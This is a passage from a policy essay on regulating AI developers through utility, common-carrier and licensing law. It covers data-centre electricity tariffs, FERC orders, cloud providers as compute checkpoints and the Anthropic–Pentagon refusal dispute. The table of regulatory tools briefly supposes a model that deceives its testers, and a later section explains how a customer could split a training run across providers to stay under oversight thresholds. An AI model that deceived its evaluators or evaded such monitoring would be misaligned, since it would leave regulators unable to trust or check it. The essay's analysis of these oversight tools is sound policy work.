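This would still let Anthropic favour long-term partners, its stated preference, by offering every customer guaranteed capacity in return for a long contract. Windsurf could have signed one, and Anthropic would have had to honour it even if OpenAI bought Windsurf. A start-up that could not afford the commitment would still be served last.

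### Paying for frontier training

Cloud companies fund much of frontier AI. By 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, brought in about 60 per cent of the company's operating income. Investors have provided some of their support as cloud credits, which Ramzanali's bill would ban.

Ramzanali argues that a break-up need not hurt shareholders. They would own shares in both companies, which might be worth more apart because a separate AWS could win customers who dislike renting from a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman add that a cloud company with no AI products would have to compete by improving its cloud. These are good answers for shareholders and cloud customers, but they leave open who would pay for Anthropic's next training run.

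AI developers would probably keep some of their funding. The bill's limits apply to owning 25 per cent or more of a developer, seeing its sensitive information or influencing its strategy, so a cloud company might be able to keep a small, passive stake. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, reported at 14 per cent in 2025, might qualify. Google could sell its cloud business and keep training Gemini on its own computers with money from advertising, much as AT&T kept most of Bell Laboratories and the long-distance profits that helped pay for it. OpenAI has large revenues and other investors.

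A newer developer with neither would have more trouble. Today it can give a cloud company a share of its business and some influence over its plans in exchange for computing power, which the bill would forbid. Frontier training would continue after a separation, but fewer companies might be able to afford it at first, which would work against the competition separation is meant to create.

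## What can electricity regulators already demand of AI data centres?

Almost every large AI cluster is a customer of a public utility, although no cloud company or model developer is yet regulated as one. State utility commissions therefore already have considerable say over when a cluster gets power, what it pays and what its owner must promise first.

A commission regulates the electric company and has no direct authority over the data centre. The company may serve customers only on terms the commission approves. The commission can make those terms demanding, but it generally can't tell the company to turn a lawful customer away, because the company has a duty to serve.

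Utilities usually spread the cost of new lines and power plants across everyone's bills. This worked when customers arrived gradually, because one more shop or factory made little difference. But a single data centre can require almost as much investment as a whole existing class of customers (Glosser 2026, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*). If it closes early or never opens, everyone else pays for equipment that nobody uses. Many states now have large-load tariffs, special prices and conditions meant to put that risk on the large customer.

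### A 12-year contract in Ohio

AEP Ohio, an electric company with 1.5 million customers, had stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio because its transmission lines could not carry the extra load. In May 2024 it asked the state commission for a special tariff. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others proposed one set of terms, while AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart proposed another. The commission chose the second set in July 2025 and told AEP Ohio to lift its moratorium as soon as possible (PUCO (2025)).

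AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centres of 25 megawatts or more. The developer must already control a site, state how much power it will want and when, and pay up to $100,000 for an engineering study. It then has 60 days to sign a contract for electricity service and an agreement to repay everything AEP Ohio has spent on construction if the developer cancels the project or delays it by more than a year.

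Suppose a developer contracts for 500 megawatts, and the charges that count towards the minimum payment are $10 per kilowatt a month, a figure invented for illustration. A site of that size must pay for at least 85 per cent of its contracted capacity, or $51 million a year, even if it uses no electricity. The minimum under the previous tariff was 65 per cent, according to the law firm Vorys. The developer may take up to four years to reach full load, starting at no less than half, and must then remain a customer for eight more. Over the 12 years it owes at least $553 million.

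It must also provide a guarantee or collateral for half of that, about $277 million, unless it has a strong credit rating and more than ten times that sum in cash. Google would probably pass that test and a start-up would not, so a rule written to protect households also favours the largest companies. Terms differ between utilities. Evergy, for example, asks for two years of minimum bills as collateral, according to Latitude Media's *The unsettled landscape of large load tariffs*.

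The Ohio developer can leave after the ninth year by paying an exit fee of three years' minimum charges, or $153 million. Only three years of the contract would be left, so leaving costs as much as staying. If the developer replaces its chips every five years, it must commit to buying power for chips that nobody has designed yet.

Some states add duties for emergencies. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to be able to shut down or switch to backup generators when the grid operator would otherwise have to black out other customers. Elsewhere, participation is often voluntary, and some utilities offer faster connection or lower minimum payments to customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is under stress.

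### What happened to the queue

Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30,000 megawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). Customers seeking about 13,000 megawatts were willing to pay for the engineering study. AEP Ohio reported in February 2026 that customers had signed contracts for only 5,642 megawatts. It had signed data-centre contracts for another 12,219 megawatts before the tariff, so the total was still almost 18,000. Recent peak demand from all customers in its territory has been 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts.

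AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association replies that the 30,000 megawatts was a figure for the press, which the company never used in its planning forecasts, according to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Both could be right. Developers often ask several utilities for power for one project, and a large fee is a good way to find out which requests are serious. But the numbers don't separate the missing projects that were speculative from those that went to a state with easier terms.

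The tariff has not kept out the biggest customers. In March 2026 the developer SB Energy announced a campus of about 10 gigawatts at a former uranium enrichment plant in Piketon, and committed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines (AEP Ohio (2026)). The campus could eventually use as much power as all of AEP Ohio's present customers do at their peak. By October the project had helped raise the contracted large loads of AEP Ohio's parent company by 22 per cent, to 84 gigawatts across all its territories (Howland (2026)).

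The parent company also raised its investment plan by 30 per cent, according to the title of Howland's article. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have a strong reason to welcome large clusters and are unlikely to be strict gatekeepers.

### What the states have done

By September 2026, 25 states had approved at least one large-load tariff and seven more were considering one, according to *Large Load Projects and Tariffs* (2026) from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities. An earlier count by the Smart Electric Power Alliance, which seems to use a broader definition, found 77 tariffs in place or pending in 36 states. Regulators approved 29 of them in 2025, about twice as many as in the previous seven years combined.

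Some legislatures have gone further. Since July 2026, Idaho has required any new load above 50 megawatts to have a contract that the commission approves. The contract must not harm other customers. The new customer must pay for all the plants and lines the utility would not otherwise need, and must post enough security to protect other customers if it leaves.

It is too early to say whether these rules keep household bills down. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit, told Utility Dive that many states have not yet reached the complicated step of dividing costs among customers. She said other customers' rates could still rise if commissions do it badly.

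### What FERC has decided

States control retail electricity service, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. A large data centre often needs services that fall under both state and federal jurisdiction.

FERC's first big decision concerned data centres built beside power plants (co-location). Amazon has a data centre next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Co-location can be much faster than waiting for new lines, but if an existing plant switches to serving one private customer, the public loses its output. In December 2025 FERC allowed co-location in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, and told PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service for it. The owner of an existing plant must pay for the upgrades needed to keep the system reliable, and can't withdraw the plant's capacity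 from the grid until they are working, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

In October 2025, the energy secretary asked FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads. Instead, in June 2026, FERC ordered each of six regional grid operators to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts at one site. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres.

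FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission to serve such customers, but left retail prices and the choice of sites to the states. Soon afterwards, on 9 October, it rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut off large new customers first in a shortage unless they brought new generation with them. FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). One commissioner, David Rosner, agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said the states had to make that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

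The six operators answered the June orders in November. PJM proposes to let a data centre connect sooner if it can cut its use within five minutes of an instruction. A customer that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. New England's operator would require large customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supplies. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the proposals use many of the same tools but do not form a national policy. FERC has not yet ruled on them, and PJM has asked for several of its changes to take effect in March 2027.

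The SHIELD Act, a lighter approach proposed in Congress, would encourage states to treat large loads as a separate class of customer and to give priority to those that bring zero-emission generation or reduce peak demand, according to the research institute EPRI.

### Commissions as AI regulators

NYU CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators*, based on interviews with commissioners and staff in 12 states, argues that state utility commissions are becoming important regulators of AI. It says they have five kinds of authority over data centres: making rules, setting rates, granting permits, planning and advising. It urges people who work on AI policy to take part in commission hearings, which are usually public but hard to find. Glosser thinks that analysts who ignore the states overestimate what federal policy can do.

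Utility commissions can affect where companies build data centres, how soon and at what cost. It is less clear that this amounts to governing AI, because a commission can approve every power line and substation without learning anything about the models.

Commissions get some useful information. Applicants to AEP Ohio must disclose the location, final load and growth schedule years before cooling equipment could appear in satellite images. In October PJM also began a registry in which utilities must report customers that use large amounts of power at one site. But the registry also includes factories, and electricity use alone does not identify who rents the chips. The Edison Electric Institute's list names OpenAI as the customer for a 3.2-gigawatt project near Savannah, Georgia, but describes another project of up to 1,000 megawatts only as a data centre in Michigan. *Nine Ways to Address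 the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends that public tariffs govern all the rates and terms that utilities give large customers, which would at least make special deals visible.

A utility may learn slightly more from the meter. In a big training run, thousands of chips pause and restart together, which makes the site's power use swing sharply. Engineers need to know about these swings, and AEP Ohio asks developers how their load will behave. A utility might infer from the pattern that a company is training a model, but it couldn't tell what the model is for, such as predicting how proteins fold or breaking into computers.

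Commissions can also cause delay, though they rarely want to. In Ohio, the utility imposed the moratorium because its lines had no spare capacity, and the commission ended it. The Ohio commission describes its role as ensuring adequate, safe and reliable utility service at fair prices. A commissioner who thought a developer's next model was dangerous would have no obvious legal ground for refusing the developer power, and no staff able to assess the danger.

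Courts have been wary of utility regulators who pursue unrelated goals. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the commission's duty to serve the "public interest" meant securing plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The commission could stop companies from charging customers for the costs of discrimination, but it had no general power to end discrimination. State commissions work under different statutes, but one that denied service on AI safety grounds would probably face the same objection.

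Some warnings about the limits of utility regulation come from within the industry. The Ohio manufacturers are challenging AEP Ohio's tariff in the state's Supreme Court because it singles out one kind of customer, and they ask, "Which type of business is next on the utility's chopping block?" Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026) predicts that AI companies will spend heavily to influence rates and utilities' investment plans. It also reminds regulators that their obligation to meet AI's demand for power is governed by the public interest, not by the companies' preferred terms. If commissions also controlled AI safety, those companies would have even more reason to try to capture them.

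Utilities could also abuse wider discretion. In August 2026 a developer accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to block a data centre, according to *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026). Whether or not that accusation is true, a utility that could cite AI risk would have an excuse for refusing service that a commission could hardly check.

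A legislature could avoid most of these problems by having the utility check only for a registration certificate. Electric companies commonly wait for a local inspector to approve a building's wiring before they switch on the power. A state could likewise forbid them to connect a cluster above a certain size until its owner had registered the site, its main tenants and its computing capacity with an agency that understands AI. The check would work best before connection, because cutting off a working cloud data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that rent computing there.

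### Leaving the grid, or the state

A company can avoid much of this by generating its own power, but regulators keep some control if it stays connected to the grid. Suppose a data centre uses 300 megawatts and has a 300-megawatt gas plant on site. It still relies on the grid whenever the plant fails. PJM proposes letting customers subtract at most 50 megawatts of on-site generation from their use, so this data centre would count as using 250 megawatts.

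A data centre that never connects to the grid is outside those rules, and some states have made it easier to stay off the grid. A 2025 Utah law lets very large new customers buy power from private suppliers whose systems are separate from the utility's. The developer would still need environmental permits and usually a gas pipeline, so the site would be hard to hide, but a utility could not withhold power from it.

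Full independence from the grid is expensive because the owner has to pay for spare generators, and turbines may take years to arrive. Many companies therefore use on-site power only until the grid can supply them. Two large AEP Ohio customers, for instance, have contracted for 100 megawatts of fuel cells so that they can start work while the grid expands. The commission has some leverage over such companies because they still want a grid connection eventually, but they may train models for several years before they get one.

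Moving to another state is often easier. Many legislatures still offer incentives to attract data centres, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A state that added AI conditions to its tariff could lose the investment and tax revenue to a neighbour without making any model safer.

Federal rules would be harder to avoid, but FERC's June orders went only to the six regional grid operators. OpenAI's Savannah project will buy power from Georgia Power, which belongs to none of them. Its Stargate site in Abilene is on the main Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority.

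## Can utility and common-carrier rules guard against dangerous AI?

A common carrier must serve customers it would rather turn away, but an AI developer often prevents misuse by refusing a customer or a request. Railways, telephone companies and airlines have dealt with versions of this conflict for more than a century. Congress and regulators usually kept the duty to serve, added exceptions, and let someone other than the carrier make the final decision about what was too dangerous.

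### Exceptions to the duty to serve

Railways carry explosives, poisonous gases and nuclear waste. In the 1970s several eastern railways tried to stop carrying spent nuclear fuel as common carriers. The Interstate Commerce Commission would not let them, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 1979. Other federal agencies had set safety standards for those shipments, and a railway could not refuse a shipment that met the standards just because the railway thought them too weak. In 2009 the commission's successor told Union Pacific to quote prices for hauling chlorine from Utah to Texas and Louisiana, although the railway argued that buyers there could get chlorine from nearby plants, with less risk to the towns along the line.

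Under a 1961 gambling law, a telephone company must cut off a customer's line, after giving reasonable notice, if the police notify it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal betting across state lines. The company does not have to decide whether the customer is guilty. The customer cannot win damages from the company for complying, but can ask a court to restore the service.

To protect the telephone network, the FCC in the 1970s required manufacturers to register their devices and show that the devices met technical limits. AT&T, which sold competing devices, no longer judged which ones were harmful. Airlines have more discretion, because federal law lets them refuse any person or cargo they decide might be "inimical to safety". They must also check passengers' identities and deny boarding in certain cases. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) cites these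 duties as a precedent for AI.

A law that made AI developers common carriers could adapt each of these exceptions:

- **Dangerous goods:** a developer need not give listed kinds of high-risk help, such as designing a pathogen, except to customers that a safety agency has approved.
- **Unlawful use:** a developer must cut off a customer when the police or the agency sends written notice, and the customer can appeal.
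- **Harm to the service:** a developer may suspend an account at once if it attacks the developer's systems or runs an agent that is out of control, and the agency reviews the suspension within days.
- **Identity:** a developer must check who its large customers are and refuse those who will not say.

These exceptions would be harder to apply to AI, because a developer often cannot tell whether a request is dangerous. A railway knows that a tank car holds chlorine because the shipper has to label it, but a vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack may ask for help with a virus in the same words. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests no matter who makes them, and these refusals happen too quickly for written notice or a hearing.

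A model that refuses the same request from every customer does not discriminate among them, but it may still breach a common carrier's duty to serve if the request is lawful. A commission would have to decide which refusals are reasonable. It could not review millions of them one by one, but it could approve a developer's written refusal policy and check a sample of refusals against it.

Equal treatment is harder to reconcile with favouring trusted customers. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, and the developer wants hospitals and banks to have it a month before everyone else so they can fix their own systems. A nondiscrimination rule would need to allow this as a reasonable difference in treatment, even though a developer could use the same excuse to give a business partner a head start.

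### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in military work.

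Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises her ruling as allowing a customer to reject a supplier's terms and a supplier to refuse a customer's demands, but barring the government from using its other powers to punish the refusal.

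On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent because the statute before it covers "any person", whereas the one in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had declined some requests from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*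 (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful purposes", which is close to what a common carrier has to offer. If Congress had made Anthropic a carrier, the company could not have used the exception for unlawful use to refuse. It would have needed a published term that banned fully autonomous weapons for every customer, and a commission willing to call that term reasonable. Commissioners whom the president appoints might be reluctant to approve a restriction that his defence secretary opposes.

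Some people would welcome that outcome because they think elected officials should decide how the military uses a technology. Anthropic's best answer is that a use may be lawful simply because Congress has not yet considered it. Most surveillance laws, for instance, were written before software could read everyone's messages. Under a carrier's duty to serve, the supplier could not refuse such a use, so the public would lack that safeguard until Congress acted.

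The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic without a carrier law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government considers operationally necessary. According to Mondaq, the majority also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the military even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. A developer could therefore lose government business for training its models to refuse dangerous requests.

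### What each utility tool would reveal or stop

Utility commissions also have powers that do not depend on whom a company serves. The table shows how a commission could use them to deal with a dangerous model if a legislature extended them to developers and cloud companies.

| Tool | During training | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Entry certificate | Could stop a large cluster or training run before it starts | Could delay a release until the model passes tests |
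| Access to books | Reveals spending on chips, data and staff, but not what the model can do | Reveals revenue and large customers, but not what they use the model for |
| Tariff conditions | Could make a cloud company's customers identify themselves and declare large runs | Could require identity checks and ban some uses |
| Incident reports | Could reveal stolen weights or a model that deceived its testers, if the law counts these as incidents | Reveal misuse and accidents, usually after the harm |
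| Prudence review | Could penalise a reckless run, but only afterwards | Could stop a company from charging customers for the cost of its mistakes |
| Price caps | Reveal and stop almost nothing | Make the model cheaper for everyone, including attackers |

The entry certificate is the strongest of these because regulators can use it before anyone is harmed. State commissions grant certificates based on whether customers need a power plant, so certifying AI would require a new test. The review would also have to be quicker. A nuclear reactor can run for decades after taking years to approve, but an AI model would be obsolete after a review that long.

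In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes registration as a lighter form of entry control. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data it used, how it tested the model, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that a worker may legally work in the country. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers' software could check for a suspension each time it called the model.

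That gives the government a quick way to halt most commercial use, including use of foreign models. It would do little to stop a criminal from running a copy of an open-weight model, since the criminal would not check the register. It also depends on developers reporting their own test results honestly, at least until the agency has staff who can repeat the tests.

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how fully it reports them as well as on how safe it is. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear* examined French nuclear plants and found that local monitoring led managers to follow the reporting rules more closely, but did not significantly increase the care they took over safety. Similarly, if one AI developer reports 20 incidents and another reports two, the first may just be more honest. If a regulator punished developers for the number of incidents they reported,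 they would report fewer.

Access to a developer's financial records would help regulators detect large training runs, because their cost is hard to hide. An auditor who saw $2 billion spent on computing with no matching product could ask what the company had trained. Answering that would still require people who can test models.

### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Heim and colleagues would give part of the job to the companies that supply computing power. They propose four roles for these companies, which they call compute providers:

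- As a securer, a provider protects the weights, data and software in its data centres from theft.
- As a record keeper, it keeps track of who uses large amounts of computing power.
- As a verifier, it checks large customers' identities and whether their work matches what they have declared.
- As an enforcer, it slows down or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules, for instance by training a very large model without notifying the government.

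Providers already keep many of the necessary records. For billing, they log how many chips each customer rents and for how long, from which they can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform at most about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. But chips in a training run often achieve only about 35 per cent of their peak speed, which would reduce the total to about 6 × 10²⁵. The provider therefore cannot tell from billing records alone whether the customer crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It can make a better estimate by measuring power use, traffic between machines and how busy the chips are.

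The same measurements help identify the type of work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside internet. Researchers used data on more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT to identify AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy.

Heim and colleagues warn that this may not be accurate enough for a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary more. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared frontier training runs. A test that is right 95 per cent of the time would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990. The provider would therefore have to ask customers for an explanation before reporting or cutting off anyone.

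A customer might also split a training run among several providers to stay below the threshold with each one. If the threshold is just above today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, the customer would need about ten providers, and few companies have clusters that large. Splitting becomes easier as efficiency gains reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires.

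Providers do not normally look at customers' code or data, and Heim and colleagues think they should not start. A provider therefore can't tell whether a customer trained its model on genetic sequences, or whether the model passed a safety test. Confidential computing may eventually help by using a protected area inside the chip to certify a fact, such as a model's score on a particular test, without revealing the model. In 2024 developers had yet to prove these methods in commercial use.

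Heim and colleagues want to cover only customers with enough compute to build frontier models, partly because privacy matters less for a handful of large companies than it would for millions of individuals. Foreign customers may still worry that an American provider would pass their secrets to the US government. In 2022 it used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

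A more serious weakness is that some developers own their data centres. Google trains Gemini on its own machines, so it would have to report its own violations. A close partnership between a cloud company and a developer creates a similar conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, a whistleblower scheme and a register of chip sales for these cases, but a regulator that inspects the developer directly has less need for an intermediary.

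Structural separation would make cloud companies more reliable intermediaries, because a company with no stake in AI models would have less reason to protect a developer. Narechania and Sitaraman proposed separation mainly to protect competition, but this is a safety argument for it. Ramzanali's cloud bill, however, exempts companies that run computing only for their own use, which would leave the biggest gap open. A cloud company with a duty to serve also could not enforce safety rules unless the law allowed it to refuse service on a safety agency's orders.

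The United States has tried to require part of this scheme. In January 2021 an executive order required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. Under President Biden's 2023 order, the rules would also make the companies report foreign customers who trained large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, compared it to the "know your customer" rules that other industries follow.

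The rule then stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, the basis for the reports on training. The proposal was also a poor fit for frontier AI because it would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, however small, but on no American ones. Heim and colleagues propose checking both, but only customers who use compute on a frontier scale.

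### Does economic regulation make an industry safer?

A regulated monopoly might be safer than a company with competitors, because it has nobody to race and can pass the cost of precautions on to its customers. Nuclear power is a good test, because state commissions set the price of electricity while a separate agency, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulated safety by licensing and inspecting the reactors.

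From the late 1990s, as states opened power generation to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that charged market prices. The NRC supervised both the sold and unsold reactors throughout. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. Suppose the sold reactors went from one unsafe event a year to 0.5, while the unsold reactors went from one to 0.7. The method would attribute 0.3 of the drop at the sold reactors to nationwide trends and the remaining 0.2 to the sale. It works if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

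Hausman found that safety improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, with fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Earlier research found that the sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the reactors had fewer problems even though they were running more.

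Hausman thinks the reason was financial. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales for each day it is shut down. An independent owner bears that loss, whereas a utility that can recover its costs from customers may bear less of it. Owners therefore had a reason to prevent shutdowns by improving maintenance.

The finding has not held up entirely. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods of such studies, Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, and no significant effect once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that ending price regulation made reactors safer is therefore weak, but neither study found that it made them more dangerous.

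Regulation of air travel and railways was similarly divided. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled safety, and the FAA kept its powers when Congress abolished price controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001) reports that both industries generally had better safety records after deregulation. Railways halved their workforce but spent five times as much each year on track maintenance. Aviation had already been getting safer for decades, so deregulation may have contributed little to its later improvement.

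The same study found problems that averages can hide. Safety suffered after some mergers and at some new airlines, and the link between poor profits and safety problems was strongest among small, unprofitable companies. The FAA lost staff and money around the time of deregulation, and later found it had too few people for the extra work. Railway regulators and the British nuclear inspectorate began to review major mergers and staff cuts in advance. An AI regulator could likewise review a developer's plans to merge or cut its safety team.

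These industries suggest that controlling AI prices would do little for safety, although the comparison with nuclear power has limits. A reactor fault that causes a shutdown costs the owner money, whereas a developer may keep earning money from a model that helps someone plan an attack. Hausman's results also depend on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and the United States has had no nuclear catastrophe from which to measure the worst risk. A developer without such a regulator has less to lose from neglecting safety, whether or not a commission sets its prices.

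Protection from competition might still ease the pressure to release a model before it is ready. The nuclear evidence is a poor test of that argument, because a reactor owner gains nothing by producing a kilowatt-hour first. But even a single American utility would face pressure from foreign developers, and the country would depend on one company's judgement.

### What goes into a model

*Public Utility for What?* (Cohen, 2026) argues that the utility model is well suited to questions about who gets access to a service, but much less to questions about how the service is built or where its inputs come from. Cohen's main concern is training data. Developers trained their models on text from an internet that rewards particular kinds of content and that large platforms had organised to collect information about people and influence their behaviour.

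Cohen traces two problems to these datasets. Models present invented information as fact, which she calls simulation, and they produce amoral or antisocial content, which she calls sociopathy. Equal access would solve neither problem, because a developer that gave every customer the same model on the same terms would also give them the same faults. Price regulation might make the faults worse by encouraging the developer to buy cheaper data.

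One could reply that utility law does control inputs. A commission can refuse to let customers pay for a coal plant, and many states require electric companies to get part of their power from renewable sources. Water companies must meet federal limits on lead and bacteria. A legislature could similarly require an AI developer to document its training data or keep certain material out of it.

As the reply shows, lawmakers can add duties of this kind to a utility regime, but in most of these examples they needed separate laws to do it. Cohen herself cites the history of energy and water regulation as evidence that the traditional model could not cope with such problems. The technical task is also harder for AI, because developers often can't tell which documents caused a model's unwanted behavior, whereas chemists can measure lead in water and know how it harms children. For now, it is therefore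 easier to justify requiring developers to disclose their data than to justify a detailed list of what they may use.

### A separate safety regulator

An agency devoted to AI safety could oversee AI development from data and training to release. It would also have to decide which companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this should depend on the size of the developer rather than a property of each model. A law might cover any company whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing for it, exceeds a set amount. They expect this to cover five to ten American firms.

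The argument starts with the failure of compute thresholds. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and such models perform better with more computing time per question. A threshold based only on training operations does not account for that improvement.

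Counting training operations is also becoming harder. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run, or have a model discover a better method for training the next one with little compute. States could disagree about which operations to count in each case. Measuring a company's total spending instead avoids most of those disputes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers arise before a model is finished. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. An employee could sabotage a safety system or steal an algorithm that no released model yet uses. A regulator that supervises the whole company can ask how the company guards its secrets, who has access to its training systems and how it responds to bad test results.

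State utility commissions supervise whole companies, including their accounts, investments and dealings with affiliates. That experience would help an AI regulator enforce rules that apply once a developer's spending passes a limit, since a developer might try to stay below the limit by moving its research into a subsidiary or a partner. The regulator could borrow utilities' uniform accounting rules without also imposing a duty to serve or setting prices.

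A spending trigger would cover a company that spends heavily on harmless research but miss a small developer that cheaply copies a dangerous ability a few months later. Registering individual models could catch some of these small developers, at least those that sell to businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that regulating companies should replace every rule on models and their uses.

An agency guarding against dangerous AI would need powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) than to those of a utility commission. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants and can order a reactor to shut down, while a utility commission relies mostly on documents and hearings. If Congress also made developers common carriers, it would have to specify that a safety order overrides the duty to serve. Otherwise, a developer might have to violate one to comply with the other.

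Heim and colleagues would put the new authority in the Commerce Department, partly because one department could consider both the industry's opportunities and its risks. The history of nuclear power is a reason for caution. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety for two decades, and critics complained that it put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no duty to help the industry grow.

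## What would it mean to make AI developers trustees for the public?

An AI developer decides what its models will refuse, what values to train into them and which customers get the newest model first, just as a broadcaster chooses its programmes. A trustee licence would let the developer keep making those choices but hold it accountable for them. This goes further than a safety agency, which could stop a dangerous model but would leave the developer free to run the rest of its business as it liked.

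Each of the main federal proposals of 2026 contains only parts of that bargain. Some of the missing parts have had supporters elsewhere, and others are only inferred from broadcasting.

### The parts of a licence

Congress would have to decide what the licence covers. A licence for large computing clusters would most closely resemble a broadcast licence, because a cluster is the nearest equivalent of a transmitter. This version has few supporters, and most proposals about clusters would require only registration. A licence for each training run would let officials act before a dangerous model exists, but they would have to judge the model before anyone could test it.

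Licensing each release has much more support. By the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes a test that frontier models would eventually have to pass before release in the United States. In a blog post quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the government should have the power to block a model after outside testing.

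Licensing the whole company would be closer to broadcasting regulation, because the FCC licensed stations rather than approving individual programmes. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models.

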